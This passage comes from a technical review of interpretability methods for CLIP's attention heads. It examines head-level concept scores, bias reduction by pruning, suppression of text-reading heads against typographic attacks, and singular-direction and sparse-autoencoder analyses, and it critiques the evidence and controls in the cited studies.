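In the same paper, Madasu and colleagues claim that heads with a high CCS are the main contributors to social bias in CLIP. They put 104 occupations into neutral sentences such as "A photo of biologist" and examined whose pictures the models matched best to each sentence. The pictures came from FairFace, which contains face photos balanced by race, gender and age, and from SocialCounterFactuals, which contains generated images of otherwise similar people who differ in race and gender.

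They measured bias with MaxSkew. In its usual definition, one takes the K images that best match a text t and compares each group's share of them, f_a(t), with the share p_a that the group would have in an unbiased result:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}K(t) = \max_a\, \ln\frac{f_a(t)}{p_a}$$

A skew of 0 means that every group has its fair share. With two groups of equal size, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69. The published values reach 43.55 for gender, so they must have been multiplied by 100. On that scale, a race skew of 61.75 means that the most over-represented group appears about 1.85 times as often as it should. A gender skew of 41.24 means that one gender fills about three-quarters of the places.

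For FairFace, K is 900. Removing the heads with a CCS of 5 gave these results:

| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Change | Gender, before | Gender, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 61.75 | 60.47 | −1.28 | 41.24 | 41.11 | −0.13 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 49.20 | 48.32 | −0.88 | 21.35 | 20.97 | −0.38 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 64.61 | 55.55 | −9.06 | 40.19 | 38.21 | −1.98 |
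| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 59.21 | 56.72 | −2.49 | 43.55 | 43.11 | −0.44 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 59.28 | 59.75 | +0.47 | 34.70 | 32.23 | −2.47 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 61.92 | 55.59 | −6.33 | 43.02 | 39.17 | −3.85 |

Skew falls in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but it changes by less than 2.5 in nine of the 12. In OpenAI's ViT-L-14, race skew rises slightly, which contradicts the statement that pruning reduces both kinds of skew in every model. The largest reduction, in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, only brings the most over-represented group from 1.91 to 1.74 times its fair share. Ranking the photos at random would give a race skew of about 10, because some group is always over-represented by chance.

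The reductions on SocialCounterFactuals look much larger in relative terms:

| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 3.65 | 2.43 | 4.05 | 1.22 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 2.43 | 0.81 | 2.42 | 1.62 |

These values are so low that a few retrievals may account for all of them. Every number in the table is, to within 0.01, a whole multiple of 0.4055, which is ln 1.5. A skew of ln 1.5 arises when a group gets three places and its fair share is two. This can easily happen here, because K is only 4 for gender and 12 for race. The simplest reading of the 4.05 is that about ten retrievals in every hundred had one image too many from some group and the rest were perfectly balanced. After pruning, it would be about three in every hundred, a 70% reduction in a bias that was already very small.

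The larger gap in the argument is that the May 2025 bias tables omit results for pruning low-scoring and random heads, which Madasu and colleagues also pruned when testing accuracy. Without those results, the tables can't show that high-scoring heads contribute more to bias than other heads do. In the abstract of the version published that November, Madasu and colleagues nevertheless say they "prove" that high-scoring heads learn spurious correlations that amplify social biases.

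A control matters here because any damage to a model can lower its skew. If a model matches occupations to faces less well, its ranking becomes more random, and each group's share moves closer to what it should be. The models that lost more accuracy in the pruning experiment tended to lose more race skew (rank correlation 0.77 across the six models). For gender, the correlation is about zero, so general damage doesn't seem to explain those reductions.

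The head labels wouldn't have predicted the bias result either. Among the 79 heads with a CCS of 5, one is labelled "People" and one "Expressions", but none has a label for race, gender or work. The four heads labelled "Professions" or "Occupations" all score lower, three of them 0 or 1. Removing those four heads, and comparing the result with removing random heads from the same layers, would test more directly whether labels help to find the source of occupational stereotypes. The "People" head is in the LAION-2B ViT-L-14, which also has the largest drop in gender skew, but a single case could be a coincidence.

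### Heads that read text

When a picture contains writing, CLIP often classifies it by the writing instead of the object. For example, it can label a photo of a cat with the word "Goose" on it as a goose. Such typographic attacks provide another test of specialisation. If a few heads carry most of the information about writing, removing them should lead CLIP to label the photo as a cat.

Two papers from 2026 find these heads without using descriptions or labels. Both add words to the margins of ordinary images, so the position of the text is known, and then measure how much each head depends on the patches that contain it. Let A_j be the attention that the class token gives to patch j, and V_j the size of that patch's vector along some direction u in the head's space. The head's output along u is F = Σ A_j V_j, and its response to a small rise in the attention score s_j (the value from which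 the network computes A_j) is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

A positive value means that more attention to the patch would strengthen the output along u. If T is the average of the positive values over the text patches, with negative values counted as zero, and R is the same average over the other patches, then the normalised Text Attribution Score is

$$\text{nTAS} = \frac{T}{T+R}$$

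A score near 1 means the output depends almost entirely on the writing, and 0.5 means text patches count as much as any others. The researchers average this score over many directions and images, and select the heads that score well above the rest of their layer. In those heads, they move all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself.

The papers differ in how they choose the directions. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trains a sparse dictionary for each head and uses its features as the directions. It can also select heads by their low Clarity Score, which requires no added text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, use random directions, 16 for each dimension of the head. They needed 1,280 images and less than a minute of computing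 per model.

It may seem odd that random directions work. Liu and colleagues compare them to lottery tickets, a few of which happen to point towards the concept of text. There is a simpler explanation. For a random direction u with normally distributed entries, the average of the positive values depends only on the attention and on the distance between the patch's value vector v_j and the head's output o:

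$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max(0,\;A_j\langle v_j - o,\,u\rangle)\big] \;\propto\; A_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert$$

The score then roughly measures whether a head attends to text patches and gets something unusual from them, even if no direction represents text. This relation is only approximate for nTAS, which is a ratio, but it would explain why Liu and colleagues got the same accuracies in ViT-B/16 with four different sets of random directions.

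Both methods work well on five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to the very large ViT-bigG/14. These are the average accuracies from the dictionary paper. The first column is for ordinary images, and the other four are for collections with misleading text:

| Intervention | ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
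| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads chosen by nTAS | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

The method with random directions gives similar results. It reaches 71.7% on RTA-100 and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by about half a point on average. Selecting heads by Clarity Score makes this loss vary more across models, with ViT-bigG/14 losing 3.3 points. A refinement reduces that loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output is much larger than is usual for images without text.

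The dictionary paper also has a much better random control than the Waterbirds experiment. For each model, it suppresses 20 random groups of late heads, each the same size as the selected group, and compares the changes in accuracy on images with added text:

| Model | Selected heads | Random heads, average | Random heads, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 |
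| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 |

The selected heads beat every random group, though only by 0.2 points in the largest model. Random groups also did far more harm on ordinary images, with average losses of 3.9 to 11.6 points. The best random groups came close to the selected heads, perhaps because they happened to include some text heads. A single random group can therefore look like a meaningful selection, so researchers should report the full distribution of random-group results.

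Removing heads by label alone would have missed some of these heads. In OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, the only head labelled "Letters" in the published CCS lists is head 8 in layer 22, which has a high score. The dictionary paper also selects head 13 in layer 23, which responds strongly to writing. This head is in none of the lists, so it must have a CCS of 2 or 4.

The selected heads respond to more than readable words. When the researchers replaced the words in the margins with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (rank correlation 0.98) and remained similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even a ranking based on blank or plain margins predicted fairly well which heads were worth suppressing. Some of that model's "text" heads therefore seem to respond to borders in general.

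The dictionary paper also applies the procedure to the image encoders of models that answer questions about pictures, where the gains are much smaller. In Gemma-3 12B, suppressing the selected heads raised accuracy by about one point on the easy and medium questions, but suppressing one random group of the same size did equally well. The selected heads gave a better result than the random group only on the hard questions (46.90% against 46.02%). In InternVL3.5 8B, suppressing the selected heads had almost no effect, so good results in CLIP don't guarantee that another encoder has a small group of text heads to remove.

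### How much of the property remains

Removing the heads labelled with a property mostly affects the tasks one would expect, but it doesn't remove the property completely. Without its high-scoring location heads, OpenAI's ViT-B-16 still classifies the country correctly 14.09% of the time, about 30 times the rate of guessing among 211 countries. This may be partly because the experiment left lower-scoring location heads in place. The published lists include two, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10.

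Text also keeps some of its influence. On RTA-100, the five models chose the written word for 38% of images on average before the intervention of Liu and colleagues, and for 17% afterwards. Removing more heads doesn't solve this, as their results for ViT-H/14 with different thresholds show:

| Heads suppressed | Object named correctly | Written word chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% |
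| 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% |
| 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% |

The first four heads produce more than half of the improvement, and the last nine hardly change anything. About 15 heads therefore account for most of the influence that this method can remove. The remaining influence may pass through parts of the model that the ranking doesn't find, such as heads in earlier layers.

A lower influence on the answer also doesn't prove that the information is gone. One could check by training a simple classifier to recognise the background or the written word from CLIP's image vector after the intervention. If the classifier still succeeded, the property would still be in the vector, and the heads would have controlled only how strongly it affects a particular choice.

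The published accuracy losses probably understate the side effects, because the researchers mostly tested tasks that don't need the property. Classifying ordinary objects rarely requires reading, so a half-point loss there is little evidence of whether the model can still read a street sign or a medicine label. The dictionary paper acknowledges that suppressing the heads used for reading sacrifices some useful ability, and leaves measuring that loss to future work. Similarly, a model that ignores backgrounds because its location heads are suppressed may classify birds better but describe their habitats worse. If a head carries two properties, suppressing the whole head removes some of both.

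## Is a whole head the right unit to score?

Head scores give each head a single label, which assumes that one head has one role. This assumption can fail in three ways:

- **One head holds several properties.** Gandelsman and colleagues describe head 3 in layer 22 of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 with legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. The label "Objects" covers the whole list, but it hides the fact that body parts, clothes and furniture have little in common.
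- **Several heads share one property.** In a ViT-B/16, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* compares two images with misleading words. Head 7 in layer 10 picks up the word "cauliflower" on one image but misses "pot" on the other. Head 11 in layer 11 locates "pot" accurately but covers "cauliflower" only in part. Neither head alone is the model's text reader.
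- **A head acts mainly through later layers.** The scores describe only what a head adds directly to the final representation. If its main job is to prepare patch tokens for later heads, its label describes a side effect.

Smaller units can help with the first problem. The second and third require following information across heads and layers.

### Splitting a head into 64 directions

Gentile and colleagues call their method SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). It starts from a head's value-output matrix, which determines what the head writes once attention has chosen where it reads. Singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, splits this matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

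$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\, v_j\, u_j^{\top}$$

Each piece has a reading direction u_j, a writing direction v_j and a strength σ_j, called the singular value. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. If z̄ is the average of the tokens, weighted by the head's attention, the head's direct contribution becomes

$$c_{\text{head}} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,\langle u_j, \bar z\rangle\, P v_j, \qquad \bar z = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$$

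The head therefore writes along v_j to the extent that the tokens it attends to point along u_j. Gentile and colleagues applied this to the last four layers of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14. Those layers have 64 heads with 64 writing directions each, or 4,096 directions in total.

To name a direction, they map it into the space CLIP shares with text and express it as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. The concepts come from ConceptNet 5.5, a collection of about 1.35 million words and phrases. Their selection algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), works as follows:

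1. Start with the direction itself as the remainder r, and an empty set S of chosen concepts.
2. Add the concept γ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\langle \gamma, s\rangle$$

3. Recompute the weights of all chosen concepts so that their sum comes as close as possible to the direction.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new remainder, and return to step 2 until there are K concepts.

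The first term favours concepts that explain what is still unexplained. The second favours concepts that resemble those already chosen, so it does not apply in the first round. With λ = 0, COMP becomes an older algorithm, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP). The published examples use λ = 0.3 and five concepts.

For the strongest direction of head 8 in layer 23, COMP returns "pink red" with a weight of 0.31, "red telephone" with 0.16, and "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background" with about 0.15 each. The next three directions correspond to purple, blue and orange, but a score for the whole head could only identify it as a colour head.

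The mixed "Objects" head separates less clearly into directions with distinct subjects. Its strongest direction is about trousers and curtains, and its fourth is about faces and feet. But its second combines "shirt arm", with a weight of 0.30, and four concepts about tables, so a single direction can also be mixed.

A head's directions also reveal properties that its label omits. The counting head in this model is head 10 in layer 23, but the strongest direction of head 4 in layer 20 has concepts such as "two girls", "doublepack" and "two combatants". Head 4 in layer 23, which Gentile and colleagues describe as a head for people, has a direction with "tag team" and "tandem bicycles". So at least three heads seem to carry information about number.

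### Does a coherent list describe the direction?

Because COMP prefers concepts that resemble each other, we should expect its lists to look coherent even for a mixed direction. Suppose a direction combines redness with telephones, and COMP has already chosen "red". These invented numbers show the next step:

| Candidate | Match with the remainder | Similarity to "red" | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.3 |
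|---|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| telephone | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

NNOMP adds "telephone", which explains more of the direction. COMP adds "scarlet", and a reader would conclude that the direction is only about red.

Gentile and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to rate the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Their prompt improves on the Concept Consistency Score (CCS) by giving more influence to concepts with larger weights and by letting the judge answer that there is no common theme. But a high rating for a COMP list partly results from the selection rule, so it isn't independent evidence that the head is specialised.

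The lists of concepts must also be checked for fidelity, measured as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. NNOMP reconstructs the directions well but often returns disjointed lists. Taking the most similar concepts gives coherent lists but poor reconstructions, and COMP falls between the two. NNOMP's higher fidelity means that the directions contain something that the more coherent lists leave out.

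The published weights allow a rough estimate of how much is missing. Step 3 leaves a remainder perpendicular to the reconstruction, so in the space where COMP operates, the cosine similarity equals the reconstruction's length. That length can't exceed the sum of the weights.

| Head | Concepts | Sum of weights | Most the concepts can explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8 | Red | 0.91 | 82% |
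| Layer 23, head 0 | Leather | 0.59 | 35% |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Beaches and southern California | 0.49 | 24% |

The last column gives the share of the direction's squared length that each list accounts for. The third list misses at least three-quarters of one direction in a location head, even though it looks like a precise description of it. The leather list is even more uniform, and it misses at least 65% of its direction.

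Gentile and colleagues suggest that some of what remains is noise with no meaning a person could name. To test whether the remainder matters, they replaced all the directions in layer 23 with their reconstructions. Zero-shot accuracy hardly changed on four image collections, including ImageNet. This is good evidence that the concepts keep what those tasks need from that layer, but weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because the other 23 layers were intact and may carry some of the same information.

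Their image-retrieval test checks a direction's meaning without using the coherence rule, but it ranks images by how closely the class token at that layer points along the direction. The class token contains what all the heads and MLPs have added so far, so a good match shows what the direction means in CLIP but doesn't show that this head writes it on those images. The model that judged the matches also had lenient instructions, which let it accept symbolic links and give the top mark when only two of the four images fit.

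### What the weights leave out

A direction's singular value measures how strongly the head can write along it, but not how often it does. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 5, and the tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1 along its reading direction. Another has a singular value of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The first adds a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output and the second adds 2, so ranking them by singular value puts them in the wrong order. TextSpan, which uses a head's outputs on real images, would rank them correctly.

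SITH also doesn't take into account where a head attends, so two heads with the same value-output matrix would get the same descriptions even if one attended to objects and the other to backgrounds.

The sign of each direction is also arbitrary, because reversing both u_j and v_j leaves the matrix unchanged. When the attended tokens point away from u_j, the head writes along the opposite of v_j. COMP allows no negative weights, so it describes only one of these two opposite directions. A direction named "red" may be just as useful for what its opposite represents, and it might have had a different name if the decomposition had returned the other sign.

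If two singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can also rotate their directions within the plane they share. Gentile and colleagues found that the directions changed very little when they fine-tuned CLIP on images of flowers, pets and birds. This is reassuring, although fine-tuning changes a model less than training a new one does.

SITH avoids the main dependence on images, but it still subtracts the average CLIP vector of the images in CC12M before comparing a direction with text, because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space. Like TextSpan, it depends on its pool. ConceptNet gave higher fidelity than three smaller pools, including TextSpan's, but its size alone makes a close fit easier. Some of its entries are also odd, such as "facebooks", which SITH assigns to a navy-blue direction in ViT-H-14, presumably because of the company's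 logo.

### Editing single directions

If a head mixes useful and harmful information, removing only the harmful directions should work better than removing the whole head. Gentile and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue. They had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each direction's concepts referred to an outdoor scene or location, then set the singular values of the high-rated directions to zero.

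| Intervention | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions chosen with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The selected directions do far better than the same number of random ones, so their names are informative. They beat whole heads by only 2.6 points in worst-group accuracy, and that advantage may not come from using directions instead of heads, because the researchers zeroed the TextSpan heads in this comparison. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the heads' direct contributions with averages, worst-group accuracy reached 72.9%, higher than with SITH. Replacing the contributions of single directions with averages would make the comparison fairer.

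The method achieved less on the other two tasks. To improve classification, Gentile and colleagues strengthened directions related to the class names and weakened the rest. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures.

Gentile and colleagues also tried to make CLIP retrieve safe content when the query is violent or sexual. Their edit raised the share of queries with the right safe item in the top ten from 29.3% to 29.5% for unsafe texts, and from 38.9% to 40.4% for unsafe images. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. They point out that the edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model does too. Apparently the directions with unsafe names account for only a small part of how CLIP matches unsafe content.

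### Features learned from head outputs

Singular value decomposition gives at most 64 perpendicular directions per head, but a model's features need not match those directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), a neuron can take part in several features that aren't perpendicular. If this also holds for heads, a head could carry more than 64 features, and a single direction could mix several of them. Sparse autoencoders can learn far more than 64 features and don't require them to be perpendicular.

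Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to attention layers in language models. They examined every head in GPT-2 Small and estimated that at least 90% have more than one role. The estimate depends on their own interpretation of the features and doesn't transfer directly to CLIP, but it makes a single role per head a poor default assumption.

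They also asked why language models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and raise the probability of what came next. The features suggested that some of these heads specialise in long matching passages and others in short ones, and further analysis confirmed this. The nine "Locations" heads with a top CCS in OpenAI's ViT-L-14 could differ in a similar way.

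*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a 2026 study of CLIP's text-reading heads, compares separate dictionaries for each head with one of equal size trained on all the heads in a layer together. In ViT-B/16, the joint dictionary leaves 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, compared with 8.8% to 12.0% for the separate ones. But its features are spread across heads. In the two models tested, the head that contributes most to a feature supplies on average only 10% to 14% of its strength, compared with 6% to 8% expected by chance.

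This could mean that CLIP spreads many properties over several heads. It could also result from how the joint dictionary is trained, since nothing in the training favours keeping heads apart, and the freedom to combine them improves reconstruction. Separate dictionaries have the opposite bias because they assign every feature to one head by design, so they can't show that a feature belongs to only that head.

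Gentile and colleagues cite earlier findings that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries of features, so a count of how many properties a head has would need to stay consistent across several training runs. A feature that seems to represent one concept can also fail to activate because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "dog" feature might be inactive on a poodle because there is a separate "poodle" feature.

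### Effects that pass through later heads

None of these methods helps with a component whose influence reaches the output through later layers. In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues faced this problem with MLP neurons, whose direct contributions to CLIP's output are negligible. They follow what a neuron writes into each token, through every later attention head, to the output:

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i\, a_i^{l',h}\; P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\, w_n$$

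Here p_i is the neuron's activation on token i, w_n is the vector it writes, and a is the attention weight from the class token to token i in a later head. They call this the second-order effect. Like a direct contribution, it lies in the space shared with text, so they can describe it in words.

In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, neurons' second-order effects matter most in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. The first principal component captures 48.2% of the variance in a neuron's second-order effect, compared with 11.0% for its total indirect effect. Replacing each neuron's second-order effect with a constant plus a multiple of one direction hardly changed ImageNet accuracy, so the rest of the variance matters little for that task.

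The descriptions show that neurons, too, often hold several unrelated concepts. Neuron 2914 in layer 9 is associated with a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. When the pool contains common English words instead of sentences, its top matches are "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", so it looks more like a vehicle neuron. The pool affects how mixed a neuron appears, as it does for heads. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate images that mislead CLIP by including a concept that shares neurons with the wrong class. This is some evidence that the overlaps are real.

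The same approach would work for heads. If x_i is what head h in layer l writes into token i, its second-order effect is

$$\psi_{l,h}(I) = \sum_{l' > l}\sum_{h'}\sum_i a_i^{l',h'}\,P\,W_{VO}^{l',h'}\,x_i^{l,h}$$

Running TextSpan on ψ as well as on the direct contribution would show whether the two have the same theme. If they didn't, one label per head would be misleading. This would be most useful for heads in the earliest scored layer and the layers before it, since heads in the final layer have no later heads to act through. The comparison would still miss some effects, because the formula treats the later attention weights as fixed and leaves out routes through later MLPs.

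### When a head-level score is still useful

The smaller units answer questions that a head score can't, but each has its own blind spot:

| Unit | What it adds to a head score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Singular direction | Which colours, places or other concepts a head can write | Doesn't show how often the head writes them |
| Autoencoder feature | Which of a head's properties are active on a given image | May change when the autoencoder is retrained |
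| Neuron, through later heads | What a component contributes without writing to the output directly | Omits other indirect routes, and one neuron may hold unrelated concepts |

A head-level score is the natural choice for deciding which heads to switch off. All 64 directions in a head share one attention pattern, so an intervention that changes the pattern affects them all. The study of text-reading heads ranked heads in several ways and compared each ranking with the accuracy recovered by suppressing each head alone. In ViT-B/16, a simple gradient measure that uses no learned features had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the recovery, compared with 0.57 for feature-based text attribution and 0.71 for the Clarity Score. In ViT-H/14, the correlations were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.40, respectively. Learned features therefore aren't necessary for finding a good set of heads to suppress.

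Head rankings can also be more stable than the features they are based on. When the researchers retrained the ViT-B/16 dictionaries with different random seeds, the rankings of heads by Clarity Score correlated at 0.989 or higher. Averaging over many features evidently removes much of the variation between runs.

Head scores are less suitable for claims about what a head does as a whole, or for removing one property while leaving others intact. For those purposes, a score could say how much of the head its label covers. Since the writing directions are perpendicular before the final projection, their variances add up to the total variance of the head's output at that point (leaving aside the final normalisation):

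$$\text{Coverage}(h) = \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\text{Var}(\langle u_j,\bar z\rangle)\;\mathbb{1}[v_j \text{ fits } C_h]}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\text{Var}(\langle u_j,\bar z\rangle)}$$

A head could have low coverage even if all five of its descriptions fit its label. Measuring coverage would require images to estimate the variances, and it would have the same difficulties with naming directions as SITH. Judges should therefore count a direction only if its concepts also reconstruct it well.
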